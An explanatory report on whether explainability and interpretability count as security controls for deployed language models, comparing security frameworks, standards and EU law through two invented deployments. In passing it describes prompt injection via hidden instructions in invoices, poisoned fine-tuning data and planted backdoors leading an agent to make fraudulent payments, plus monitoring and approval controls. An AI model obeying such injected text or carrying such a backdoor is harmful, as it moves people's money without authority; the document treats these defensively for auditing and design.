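# Is explainability or interpretability a required security control for deployed language models?

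## Explanations, security controls and the people who need them

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing which words are likely to come next. Companies use these models to answer customers, sort documents and, increasingly, carry out tasks by operating other software. Before deploying a model, many organisations take it through a security checklist, which often includes explainability or interpretability. Whoever fills in the checklist must implement the item, justify leaving it out, or mark it not applicable, meaning that the system has nothing for the control to act on.

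A deployed system usually involves two organisations. The model provider trains the model and supplies it as a file of weights or as a hosted service. The deployer uses the model in its own product or operations. The deployer also fills in the checklist, often for a model whose internals only the provider can inspect.

### How a language model turns text into an answer

Suppose a customer types "Where is my order?" Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each number with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each vector take in information from earlier positions, so the vector for "order" can include information from "my". A second operation transforms each vector separately. The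 model's intermediate results are called activations, and they differ for every text. To compute them, the layers multiply by weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one request to the next.

At the end of the stack the model computes a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *T*, the "temperature", sets how strongly the choice favours the highest-scoring tokens. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. A two-hundred-word reply takes a few hundred runs.

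Many current models generate a lot of text before they answer. OpenAI describes its reasoning models as using internal reasoning tokens before they produce a response. The model generates these tokens by the same process as all its others, and they are not a record of its activations.

The deployer's instructions, the customer's message and any document the software fetches all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Training makes a model tend to favour the deployer's instructions but does not guarantee that it will. This makes prompt injection possible, an attack in which the model follows instructions contained in text it reads. The model's output is also only text. When an AI agent "makes a payment", the model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries out the request or refuses it.

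Nobody can review a language model's weights the way a programmer reviews source code. To require approval for large payments, a programmer writes a line that sets the limit, and a reviewer can find that line and check that no other path avoids it. A language model instead gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts billions of weights in small steps until the outputs fit the training text. Whatever rule the model ends up following is spread across weights that also affect many unrelated behaviours.

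ISO, the international standards body, distinguishes closed boxes from opaque boxes in its technical specification on explainability (2025). A closed box is a system from which an outsider can obtain only outputs. An opaque box does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form, and ISO notes that millions of parameters are not usually intelligible. Downloading a model's weights means it is no longer a closed box, but does not make it any less opaque. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) similarly cautions that anyone who runs a model with published weights can inspect its inner workings, but making use of them is hard.

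### Explainability, interpretability and their neighbours

Explainability is the ability to give a person a usable reason for a particular output of a system. Interpretability is the ability to understand the internal computation that produces a model's outputs. Someone can write the explanation "We refused your refund because the parcel came back after 30 days" without knowing anything about the model's weights. A researcher who works out which activations represent the idea of a refund is doing interpretability, but that work does not give the customer a usable reason for the refusal.

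*AI Explainability Scorecard* (Novack, 2025) draws the line in the same place, but standards bodies do not agree on it. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, nearly reverses the two words, using "explainability" for a system's mechanisms and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output. ISO uses "explainability" for both. So a deployer whose checklist gives only one of these words should find out which sense its author meant before answering.

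ISO draws a second distinction that matters more for security. An explanation may express a rationale, which names causes that did affect the decision, or a justification, which gives grounds sufficient for the decision whether or not they affected it. ISO also accepts that an explanation for an end user may put comprehension ahead of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what caused the output. Such an explanation is sensible for a customer who wants to know what to change, but it is close to useless for someone hunting an attacker, because a plausible justification leaves out the very cause they are looking for, the attacker's contribution.

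Deployers sometimes offer documentation, disclosure or logging in place of explainability, and most forms list them near it. OWASP's *General controls*, part of an AI security guide from a community of software security practitioners, treats documentation and disclosure as transparency, which it separates from explainability. Transparency there means general information about a system, such as its data sources, expected accuracy and remaining risks. In its simplest form, it means telling users that an AI is involved. This information doesn't explain any single output. Logs don't either. A log can show that the model read a certain invoice at 14:01 and requested a payment at 14:02, but not why the invoice had that effect. Still, after many incidents, a deployer would much rather have excellent logs without explainability than explainability without logs.

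### Threats, controls and assurance

A threat is a way in which harm could come to a system or through it, typically from somebody with a motive and a route to something of value. A security control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from a stated threat, and whose presence somebody can verify. NIST's older, broader glossary definition of *security control* is a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system meets its security requirements. One definition in NIST's *Security Assurance* entry, "grounds for justified confidence", emphasises the evidence over the feeling of confidence. An auditor gathers and tests that evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's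 activities, records, technologies and claims.

A bank connection that rejects any payment above €10,000 is a control, and an auditor can verify it by sending a payment of €10,001. An explanation works as a control if a person or program reads it in time and stops a payment because of it. It contributes to assurance if it gives an auditor evidence that the system resists some attack. Even a good explanation does neither if it goes into a file that nobody opens.

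### Two deployments

Two invented systems will make the differences concrete.

The first is a support assistant at an online shop. It runs on a hosted model, which the shop reaches over the internet and has not altered. Customers sign in and ask about their orders. Besides writing text, the assistant can only look up order records, and the lookup software returns only the signed-in customer's records. Those records hold names, delivery addresses, items and delivery status. The assistant cannot issue a refund, change an address or send an email. For an assistant that summarises email, OWASP likewise recommends read-only access, limited to what the user may already see. The likely attackers are people who want to see somebody else's order, and pranksters who want the assistant to write something embarrassing. A tricked assistant could still give a customer false information.

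The second is a payments agent at a bookkeeping firm, which pays invoices for sole traders and small companies. The firm downloaded a model whose provider publishes the weights (an open-weight model), trained it further (fine-tuned it) on its own past invoices and payment decisions, and runs the result on its own machines. The agent reads incoming invoices and supplier emails and sees the customers' account balances. It can submit payments of up to €10,000 each to whatever account the invoice names, without a person's approval. A member of staff must approve larger payments.

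This agent faces more dangerous attackers. A fraudster can send it an invoice with instructions hidden in the text. An insider can slip bad examples into the fine-tuning data. Before the firm downloaded the model, someone further up the supply chain may have planted a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

### Four requests for "an explanation"

Suppose the payments agent sends €9,200 of one customer's money to a bank account that the supplier has never used. Several people will ask for an explanation, and they will mean different things by it. Novack, in *Why “The AI Explained It” Isn't Good Enough*, observes that auditors want to know how a decision came about, end users want to know why, and developers want to see which inputs drove it. These differences are greater in a security setting.

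The customer wants to be told, briefly and in plain words, that the invoice carried new bank details and how to dispute the payment. ISO says more generally that end users gain most from an explanation of what they can understand and control.

The operator is the employee who has about a minute to decide whether to let the next payment through. Seeing the supplier's stored bank details next to those on the invoice would help this person more than any explanation of how the model works. OWASP notes that an explanation can reduce overreliance, for instance when the user spots an error in the model's reasoning. But a fluent reason for a fraudulent payment could just as well increase overreliance.

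An incident investigator has to establish what caused one past event, with findings that can withstand a challenge from a court, a regulator or the other party to a contract. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) work through a hypothetical case much like this one, in which a financial adviser's assistant begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. Their candidate causes include poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document in the assistant's retrieval store, prompt injection, a model update and a weakness in the software that authorises transactions. They also insist on a null hypothesis, that the model worked as built and produced the harmful output without any attack. To tell these causes apart, the investigator needs the exact text the model received, the version of the model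 that received it, and a record of what the surrounding software did.

The security auditor needs to know whether the firm's controls will hold for the next ten thousand invoices, some of them written by people who have studied the system, and may have little interest in the €9,200 itself. For that purpose, even a perfectly faithful explanation of one output is evidence about only one case. Better evidence would be a limit the auditor can try to break, an attack test someone else can repeat, or a finding about the model's internals that holds across many inputs.

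### Who can see what

How much of this evidence a person can produce depends on what they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms that most later work uses. Black-box access lets a person send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including weights and activations, and lets a person fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, code, training data and the results of internal tests. Test sets and manual attacks need only black-box access, while methods that examine the model's internal mechanisms need its weights and activations.

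The term "grey-box" can mislead, though, because its definition varies. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for a deployer that holds the logs, prompts, retrieved documents and records of tool use but nothing from inside the model. The shop with the support assistant has grey-box access by that definition, but under Casper and colleagues' definition its access to the model is black-box, or barely grey-box if the provider returns probabilities. It is therefore safer for an audit report to list the evidence than to give only the label.

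| Evidence | Shop with the hosted support assistant | Firm with the self-hosted payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, fetched records, outputs, tool requests | Yes, if it keeps logs | Yes, if it keeps logs |
| Token probabilities | Sometimes | Yes |
| Text of the model's reasoning | A summary or nothing, with some providers | The raw text, if the model writes any |
| Weights and activations | No | Yes |
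| Fine-tuning data | None exists | Yes |
| Provider's original training data | No | Usually no |

The reasoning a chatbot shows on screen may be a summary rather than the raw text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its hosted Claude models, no setting returns the raw reasoning, and recent models return no reasoning text by default. A customer can request a summary, but a different model writes it, so a company that files these summaries as evidence is filing a second model's account of the reasoning text. OpenAI makes the raw text available with its open-weight gpt-oss models, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* states that its hosted models will not offer it for the time being.

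Even if the bookkeeping firm holds the weights, it cannot examine the data on which the provider first trained the model, where an early backdoor would have entered. It may also lose the activations, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank among the most short-lived evidence in an AI system because the hardware may overwrite them within a single request. They call recovery after the fact "largely aspirational" with current tools. The firm can partly get around this if it has kept the exact weights and the complete token sequence, not just the final payment request. Because the random step in the computation is the choice of each token, feeding the recorded tokens through the model again reproduces very nearly the same activations.

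Dehghantanha and Homayoun construct a case in which parties with different access investigate the same incident. The model provider, with weights and training data, traces the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples and reports high confidence. The deploying firm can show that the suspicious retrieved document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that the policy checks ran as configured, which supports medium confidence. An outside regulator can demonstrate a pattern of harmful outputs but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its input. Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose these outcomes to illustrate their scheme, so the case does not measure how often internal methods succeed, and they warn that such methods yield indicators, not automatic proof. It is still believable that confidence falls as access narrows, and this is awkward for deployers because the party that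 notices the harm first is often the one least able to reach the evidence for its cause.

In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) say that an organisation's internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties grey-box access, and outside researchers black-box access. White-box access for internal teams assumes that the organisation owns its model. The shop's internal auditors can see no more of the hosted model's internals than the shop can, so they have to get any information about them from the provider. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that an audit of a company building on a frontier model would be fully credible only if somebody had audited that model too.

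### Two questions to keep apart

A checklist item for explainability combines two questions. The first is whether an explanation is required by a law, a regulator, a contract, a standard the organisation has promised to follow, or a customer with a right to reasons. The deployer answers this by reading documents. The second is whether an explanation, or inspecting the model's internals, would reduce a security risk in this particular system. That depends on the threats, what the available methods can detect, and whether anyone would act on the result in time.

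Whether a deployer owes people explanations and whether interpretability would improve its security are separate questions, and their answers can differ. The bookkeeping firm may owe a customer reasons for a payment even if those reasons would never stop a fraudster. It may also benefit from a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations, that flags invoices with hidden instructions, even though no customer will ever ask to see its output. A deployer that records both questions in a single entry risks marking a duty it does have as "not applicable", or presenting a message to customers as a defence against fraud.

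## What security standards ask for

Companies often compile security checklists from published standards, and a copied item loses the context needed to interpret it. A deployer that finds "explainability" on a checklist should trace the item to its source before answering it, and check whether the source binds the deployer, whom it addresses, what it requires, and what evidence would satisfy an auditor.

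The standards below are voluntary, but one can become binding when a company signs a contract that names it, seeks certification against it, or writes it into its own policy. If the bookkeeping firm has promised a client that it follows a particular framework, it has to address what that framework says about explainability, even if no regulator requires it to.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The clearest explainability requirement in a security framework is in the AI Controls Matrix, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association for cloud security. Version 1.1 (June 2026) covers 18 domains, from audit to the management of staff laptops and phones. For each control, the Alliance publishes separate guidance for each kind of company involved in an AI service.

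Two of the controls concern explainability. GRC-13 requires an organisation to establish, document and communicate "the degree of explainability needed for the AI Services". GRC-14 requires it to evaluate how explainable those services are, then document and communicate the result, "including possible limitations and exceptions".

The Alliance lets each organisation decide how much explanation a service needs. A company can decide that a service needs very little, write down why, and comply. Both controls concern explainability, as this report uses the term, and neither requires an account of the model's computation. A company could therefore comply without doing any interpretability work, even if nobody understands the model's internals.

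The checks that auditors carry out bear this out. In Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), an auditor working on GRC-13 verifies that the company:

- has derived its explainability requirements from compliance, regulatory or ethical obligations
- has set the priority of explainability with the consequences of errors in mind
- communicates regularly with stakeholders about it
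- has a documented process for selecting algorithms by explainability criteria
- is open with customers, so that they understand how decisions are made.

Threats are missing from this list. An auditor could tick every item without asking who might attack the system or how.

For GRC-14, the auditor checks that the company has a process for evaluating each AI service in the application, and explanations that people without technical training can follow. The auditor also checks that the company has documented limitations and exceptions. The Alliance's example of a limitation is an algorithm that, by its nature, can be only partly explained. Its example of an exception is a service where an error would have negligible consequences.

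The check on selecting algorithms comes closest to requiring an interpretable model. On a strict reading, a company that used a language model where a short list of fixed rules would have worked might have to defend its choice. But the auditor checks that a selection process exists and that it uses the company's own criteria, so most of the risk in GRC-13 comes from drafting those criteria carelessly. If the bookkeeping firm requires that any customer can find out which invoice led to a payment and whether the supplier's bank details had changed, ordinary software can supply both facts and the language model passes. If the firm had instead promised "a full explanation of every decision", it could not show that any language model met that requirement, and the auditor would be right to record a failure.

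#### What model providers have to show

The guidance for companies that train models is more technical. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to look for a standardised pre-release evaluation of explainability. Its examples are SHAP and LIME, which score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Auditors also expect documentation such as a model card, which briefly describes a model's uses, performance and limits.

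Even here the Alliance does not expect a transparent model. One of the limitations it tells providers to disclose is "opaque deep learning layers", which would describe every large language model on the market. A provider that admits its model is opaque has therefore met that part of the control. (The provider guidance is not a very polished text. One of its GRC-13 checks still asks whether the *application* provider is transparent, apparently carried over from the other guide.)

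The shop with the support assistant is an application provider, since it builds an application on another company's model. The bookkeeping firm is harder to classify. The Alliance defines a model provider as a company that develops, trains and distributes foundational or fine-tuned models for others to build upon. The firm has fine-tuned a model but doesn't distribute it, so by that definition it is also an application provider. But the original provider has never seen the fine-tuned version, so no one will document it unless the firm does. A sensible auditor would therefore apply the model provider checks to that part of the system.

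#### What the Alliance recommends

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) recommends "appropriate methods" for GRC-13 and gives LIME, SHAP, saliency maps, rule extraction and counterfactuals as examples. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most affected the output, and a counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Checklist authors who want something concrete will probably turn to this guide, so a method it gives as an example can end up looking like a requirement. Its advice for GRC-14 is mostly about disclosure: telling people when AI is involved, adding a "Why am I seeing this?" feature, explaining the main factors behind a recommendation, and including disclaimers.

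The Alliance calls all of this guidance and recommendations. A form that says "implement SHAP (GRC-13)" turns an example into a requirement, and the deployer is entitled to answer GRC-13 as written instead.

Some of the advice also serves a purpose other than security. The Alliance recommends testing whether end users "understand and trust" the explanations. Understanding is worth testing, but trust is a bad target when there may be an attacker, because a convincing explanation for a fraudulent payment would score well. A security test would measure how often people reject an explanation when the action it explains is wrong.

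### Governance controls and attack controls

In the governance, risk and compliance (GRC) domain, the explainability controls are listed between those for an ethics committee and human supervision, close to bias assessment. Most of the controls aimed at attackers are in other domains. Under application and interface security, the Cloud Security Alliance requires organisations to validate inputs against adversarial patterns, block unwanted outputs and set security boundaries for agents. To check the input and output controls, an auditor asks for reports from red-teaming, in which testers attack the system with its owner's permission, and for evidence that the findings led to improvements, neither of which explainability documents would provide.

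Although explainability is filed under governance, an auditor who assesses a company against the whole matrix will still check GRC-13. The matrix also mentions explainability outside the two controls. In the audit domain, the guidance for application providers lists "explainability gaps", together with integration bugs and misuse, as risks that an audit of an AI feature might cover. For model providers, the Cloud Security Alliance gives explainability tests and red-teaming as examples of technical audits that a company should formalise. These mentions are only examples in parentheses and add no requirement. Still, they are the best evidence in the matrix that the Cloud Security Alliance sees some security value in explainability, and an auditor could reasonably raise the subject because of them.

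The guidance on policy exceptions has more practical effect because it lists "skipped explainability documentation" as an example of a deviation that needs formal approval. Approved exceptions should include a justification, an expiry date and a reviewer's sign-off. A deployer whose policy adopts the matrix therefore needs an approved exception to skip the documentation.

For GRC-13, the shop might write that customers need to know they are talking to an AI and that its answers about deliveries come from the order records. For GRC-14, it could claim an exception for routine answers because a wrong delivery date does a customer little harm. It should also record as a limitation that neither the shop nor the customer can learn why the model chose its words. With those entries, the shop would have implemented both controls. Claiming an exception under GRC-14 is different from marking it "not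 applicable", because the control itself provides for exceptions. It is also hard to see how GRC-13 could be inapplicable to a working AI service, since a service that needs very little explainability still needs some degree of it.

The bookkeeping firm cannot claim that errors are negligible when its agent can send €10,000 to a stranger. It might require every payment record to identify the invoice, the bank details used and any change from the stored details. Such records would satisfy a reasonable auditor and help a customer dispute a bad payment, but they would not have stopped the €9,200 from leaving. For that, the firm would also have needed software that holds payments when the bank details change, and the security control would be that hold rather than the record.

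### OWASP's verification standard, before and after

The matrix mixes governance with security, whereas OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* tries to leave governance out. It lists security requirements for AI systems, each meant to be testable, and is written for developers, architects, security engineers and auditors. For governance frameworks, OWASP refers readers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or guides to the EU's AI Act.

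Each requirement has a level. Level 1 is for every AI application, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP suggests at least this level for most production systems. Level 3 is for high-value targets, critical infrastructure and regulated industries. The shop's assistant handles names and addresses, so it belongs at level 2. There is a good case for putting the payments agent at level 3.

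Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. The chapters cover topics such as training data, input validation, supply chains, agents and logging, and none has explainability in its title.

An earlier draft was different. It had 14 chapters, one of them on human oversight and trust, and that chapter contained most of the draft's explainability requirements. OWASP's *AI Security Controls Inventory*, an appendix that survives in a Japanese edition of the draft, indexes them by number:

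- explanations of decisions that a person can read (14.4.1)
- studies in which people judge the quality of those explanations (14.4.2)
- SHAP, LIME and other feature importance scores (14.4.3)
- counterfactual explanations (14.4.4)
- model cards, with version control (14.5)
- measures of uncertainty, with human review when uncertainty passes a threshold (14.6).

This was much more specific than anything the Cloud Security Alliance requires. A company following it would have had to produce attribution scores, which the Alliance only suggests.

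OWASP then dropped the chapter, but there is little evidence that its experts decided explainability had no place in security. The draft also had a privacy chapter, with requirements on anonymisation, deletion and consent, and no chapter in 1.0 has privacy in its title. Few people would infer from this that OWASP thinks privacy has nothing to do with security. A general narrowing of the standard better explains both changes.

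The OWASP draft's stated principles also weigh against requiring explainability. According to its preface, each requirement must directly mitigate an identified security, privacy or safety risk, and an assessor must be able to check it objectively by testing, inspection or audit. "Explain decisions in a form people can read" fits both principles poorly, because it isn't tied to a specific attack and two assessors could disagree about whether a given explanation passes. But the preface already set out these principles when the draft still had 14 chapters, so they can't be the full explanation.

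#### Why the version number matters

The change can mislead anyone working from a copied checklist. Version 1.0 has no chapter 14, so an item that cites "AISVS 14.4.3" matches nothing in it. Requirements in the remaining chapters have been renumbered too. The rotation of agents' credentials, for example, is 9.4.4 in the draft inventory and 9.4.3 in 1.0. OWASP recommends putting the version before the number, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, and treats a bare number as a reference to the latest edition. A deployer that receives a bare number on a form should ask which version the form's author used.

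OWASP's draft chapter *Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance*, whose title is unchanged in 1.0, also had a section on explainability with three requirements. Level 1 required the application to remove system prompts (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) and backend data from any explanation it gave a user. Level 2 required it to show users a confidence score or a summary of the reasoning for important decisions. Level 3 required it to log technical evidence of the model's decisions, such as feature attributions or attention maps, which show how strongly the model's attention operation linked one token to another.

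Only one of these requirements applied to every system, and it treats the explanation as a possible leak. The requirement to log data from inside the model came last, at the level meant for high-assurance systems. The draft assigned that requirement to developers alone, while verifiers shared responsibility for the other two. It also did not require anyone to act on the logged attention maps, so the logging would have produced records for a later investigation but had no effect on an attack in progress.

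The same chapter had a better requirement for evidence under a different heading. When an application retrieves documents for the model to answer from, the draft required the application to name its source documents using the retrieval software's records instead of letting the model write the names. A model may name the wrong source or invent one. The support assistant could easily meet this requirement because its lookup software can report which order record it returned, and an auditor can check that report against the database.

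#### What the draft filed under the word

Another appendix, OWASP's *AI-Assisted Secure Coding*, covers programmers who use AI tools to write software and extends the term "explainability" to the tools' code suggestions. The stated aim of its section on explainability and traceability is to help auditors and developers understand why a suggestion was made and how it came about.

At level 1, the company must log each prompt and response and the identifier of the resulting code change. At level 2, developers must be able to produce the model's citations for a suggestion, such as documentation or training data snippets. At level 3, the company must store explainability reports with its design documents and refer to them in security reviews.

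The level 1 requirement is listed as "explainability", but it only requires logging. If a flaw appears in the payments software a year later, the logs let the firm find out whether an AI suggested the faulty line and what the programmer had asked for, but not why the model suggested it. A company that already keeps such logs may be able to meet the requirement without doing anything new. A company that marks it "not applicable" because it can't see inside its model may be refusing to do something easy and useful. Companies can misjudge what they need to do if they read only the heading.

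### OWASP's advice to explain and to withhold

The AI Exchange, the OWASP guide that contains the *General controls*, lists explainability among the controls that limit the effects of unwanted model behaviour, alongside oversight and restrictions on what a model can do. Of the texts discussed so far, this gives the most direct support for calling explainability a security control, because OWASP describes unwanted behaviour as the intended result of many attacks.

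OWASP's entry on explainability is four sentences long. Besides the point about overreliance, its only claim that matters for security is that explanations of how a model works can help security assessors evaluate its risks. That is plausible, and it is a claim about interpretability. But OWASP does not say which explanations help, how an engineer should produce them or how much they reduce any risk, so an auditor could establish only that some explanation exists. OWASP's entry on limiting a model's privileges is detailed enough for an auditor to build a test from, because it covers permissions, credentials, delegation and the checking of each tool call.

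The same guide has a control called DISCRETE, in which OWASP advises organisations to minimise access to technical details that could help an attacker choose and tailor an attack. This includes details in published articles about a system and in the model's own output. OWASP acknowledges the conflict with transparency and tells readers to weigh the two.

Suppose the payments agent refuses a fraudulent invoice and tells the sender that the bank account was new, the amount was three times the supplier's average, and a filter found hidden instructions on page two. This explanation would help an honest supplier, but it would help a fraudster more by showing what to fix before the next attempt. The agent would do better to say that the firm could not process the invoice and give a telephone number.

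The firm's investigator, however, should see all three reasons. The firm can resolve much of the conflict by deciding who receives which explanation, but a checklist entry of "explanations provided" doesn't record that decision. The problem is harder when a customer has a right to reasons, because the firm can't always tell the customer from someone who has taken over the account.

For agents, OWASP extends the principle to the model itself and recommends restricting, where feasible, an agent's ability to examine its own guardrails and monitoring. When separate software decides whether an action is allowed, OWASP says the agent should receive only the answer, permit or deny, without the rules behind it. An attacker who takes control of the agent through prompt injection then can't get it to reveal those rules.

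#### An explanation that belongs to a control

OWASP's advice on human approval makes an explanation part of a security control. For high-risk actions, software outside the model should block the action until it has verified a person's approval. That person should see the requested action, the stated reason for it, relevant earlier actions, the estimated impact and whether the action can be undone. OWASP also warns against showing the approver the agent's own urgent language unfiltered.

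The bookkeeping firm needs this for payments above €10,000. Of the five items on the screen, only the stated reason has to come from the model. The firm's software can fill in the rest from its records, including the supplier's stored bank details. An auditor can test the gate by submitting a €12,000 payment without approval and seeing whether it goes through. The auditor can also test the screen by mixing a few fraudulent invoices into an employee's queue. Even a well-designed screen can stop working, because OWASP also warns of approval fatigue, where people who see many harmless requests in a row start to approve them without checking.

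### NIST, ISO, ETSI and Germany's BSI

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists "secure and resilient" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. MEASURE 2.7 covers evaluating and documenting security and resilience, while MEASURE 2.9 covers explaining, validating and documenting the model and interpreting its output in context. The framework is voluntary and sets no minimum level for either. MEASURE 2.9 is therefore not a security requirement, although an organisation that has adopted the whole framework still has to address it.

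NIST also maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls used by US federal agencies and many of their suppliers. None of its control families is devoted to explainability. NIST is now adapting the catalogue to AI systems through overlays, which select and adjust existing controls for a particular kind of system. While the overlays remain in draft, a contract that cites them should give a title and a date, just as a reference to AISVS should give a version.

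ISO/IEC 42001 is a certifiable standard for managing AI within an organisation. OWASP describes it as an extension of risk management that concerns governance rather than engineering. It does not specify how to train a model, for example. OWASP finds that the standard's guidance covers human oversight (B.9.3) but covers transparency only minimally (B.7.2, on data management). A certified company records which of the standard's controls it applies in a Statement of Applicability. Certification is evidence that the company manages its AI systems in an orderly way, but it gives an auditor little reason to believe that a particular model would resist an attack hidden in an invoice.

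ISO's dedicated AI security standard, ISO/IEC 27090, was still in development in October 2025, according to OWASP, which expected it to come out in 2026. OWASP contributed a good deal of the content for both ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282, a planned European standard on AI security. Deployers therefore have some reason to expect these standards to resemble OWASP's AI Exchange, but they should not cite either one as requiring explainability without checking the final wording.

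The British government has published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. ETSI, a European standards body, built on it for EN 304 223, its baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. One of the British code's principles is to enable human responsibility for AI systems. Explanations can help with this, because people can hardly take responsibility for outputs they have no means of judging. Here explainability supports oversight, much as it does in OWASP's approval screen. ETSI has also published a separate specification, TS 104 224, on the explicability and transparency of AI processing, as part of its work on securing AI.

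The best case for treating explainability as something an auditor can check is AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for auditing cloud AI services published by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). AIC4 includes criteria for explainability, alongside areas such as data quality, bias, and security and robustness, so a cloud provider that wants a report against it can't dismiss explainability as too vague to audit.

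But AIC4 also has a separate area for security and robustness, so the BSI, like NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, treats explainability as a quality an AI service should have in addition to security. A good result in one area does not make up for a poor result in the other. The catalogue is aimed at cloud providers. The shop could ask its model provider for an AIC4 report and file it as evidence about the hosted service, but the bookkeeping firm has no cloud provider to ask because it runs its own model on its own machines.

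The table sets out what each main text would mean for a deployer with an explainability line to fill in.

| Text | Does it bind? | Whom it addresses | What it asks on explainability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1, GRC-13 and GRC-14 | If a contract, certification or policy adopts it | Model providers, application providers and others | Set the degree needed; evaluate the degree achieved, with limits and exceptions | Written requirements, evaluation records, model cards, notices to customers |
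| AISVS 1.0 | If a contract or policy adopts it | Developers, architects, security engineers, auditors | No chapter on the subject | Tests or inspection, requirement by requirement |
| AISVS, 14-chapter draft | No, version 1.0 replaced it | Developers and verifiers | Readable explanations, attribution scores, counterfactuals, model cards | Explanations, user studies, logs |
| OWASP AI Exchange | No, it is advice | AI engineers and security staff | Explain decisions where useful; withhold details that help attackers | None specified |
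| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Organisations that build or use AI | MEASURE 2.9: explain, validate and document the model | Documentation |
| BSI AIC4 | Voluntary | Providers of AI cloud services and their auditors | Criteria in an area separate from security | An auditor's report |

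## When law or a regulator requires an explanation

A deployer may legally owe a customer reasons for a decision even if it hasn't adopted a voluntary standard such as the AI Controls Matrix, and a court can order it to give those reasons. Most of these legal duties protect the people a decision affects or help staff supervise a machine, and few concern attackers.

### Decisions a computer makes alone

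The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes about a person without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

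Lawyers argued for years about whether that phrase created a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that it does.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and a year's worth of other people's scores to compare with hers.

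The CJEU said the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can follow, so that she understands which data it used and can contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. For example, a lender could say, "With one missed payment instead of three, we would have approved you."

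The word "actually" in the CJEU's ruling is difficult for anyone using a language model, because a plausible justification that played no part in the decision is a poor answer. The court also said that a complicated process does not excuse a company from explaining it. Whether a model's stated reasons are true is a separate problem. The ruling doesn't require an account of weights or activations, which the customer could not use anyway. To test whether a fact affected the decision, a company can change that fact in the application and run the model again, even if somebody else hosts the model. Since the model chooses its tokens partly at random, the company would need to run each version many times before claiming that the fact made a difference.

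Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. It also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The judgment doesn't mention fraud filters, but the same reasoning probably lets a lender withhold a filter's exact thresholds from an applicant, though it gives the lender no basis for refusing to explain anything.

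Splitting a decision between two companies doesn't necessarily avoid the duty to explain it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with somebody. The company that calculated the score can therefore owe the explanation even if another company sent the refusal. By similar reasoning, a company has a weak claim that a human made the decision if an employee approves whatever a model recommends.

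The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in the same package as changes to its AI legislation. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the GDPR changes were still under negotiation in August 2026. A deployer should check the status of those changes before relying on the details above.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems according to their use and applies most of its requirements to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

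The Act's "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. This is different from the model provider in the earlier sections. A shop that builds an assistant on another company's model can be both the assistant's provider and its deployer.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that describe, where applicable, the system's ability to give information relevant to explaining its output. This information is meant for the deployer's staff, not the customer.

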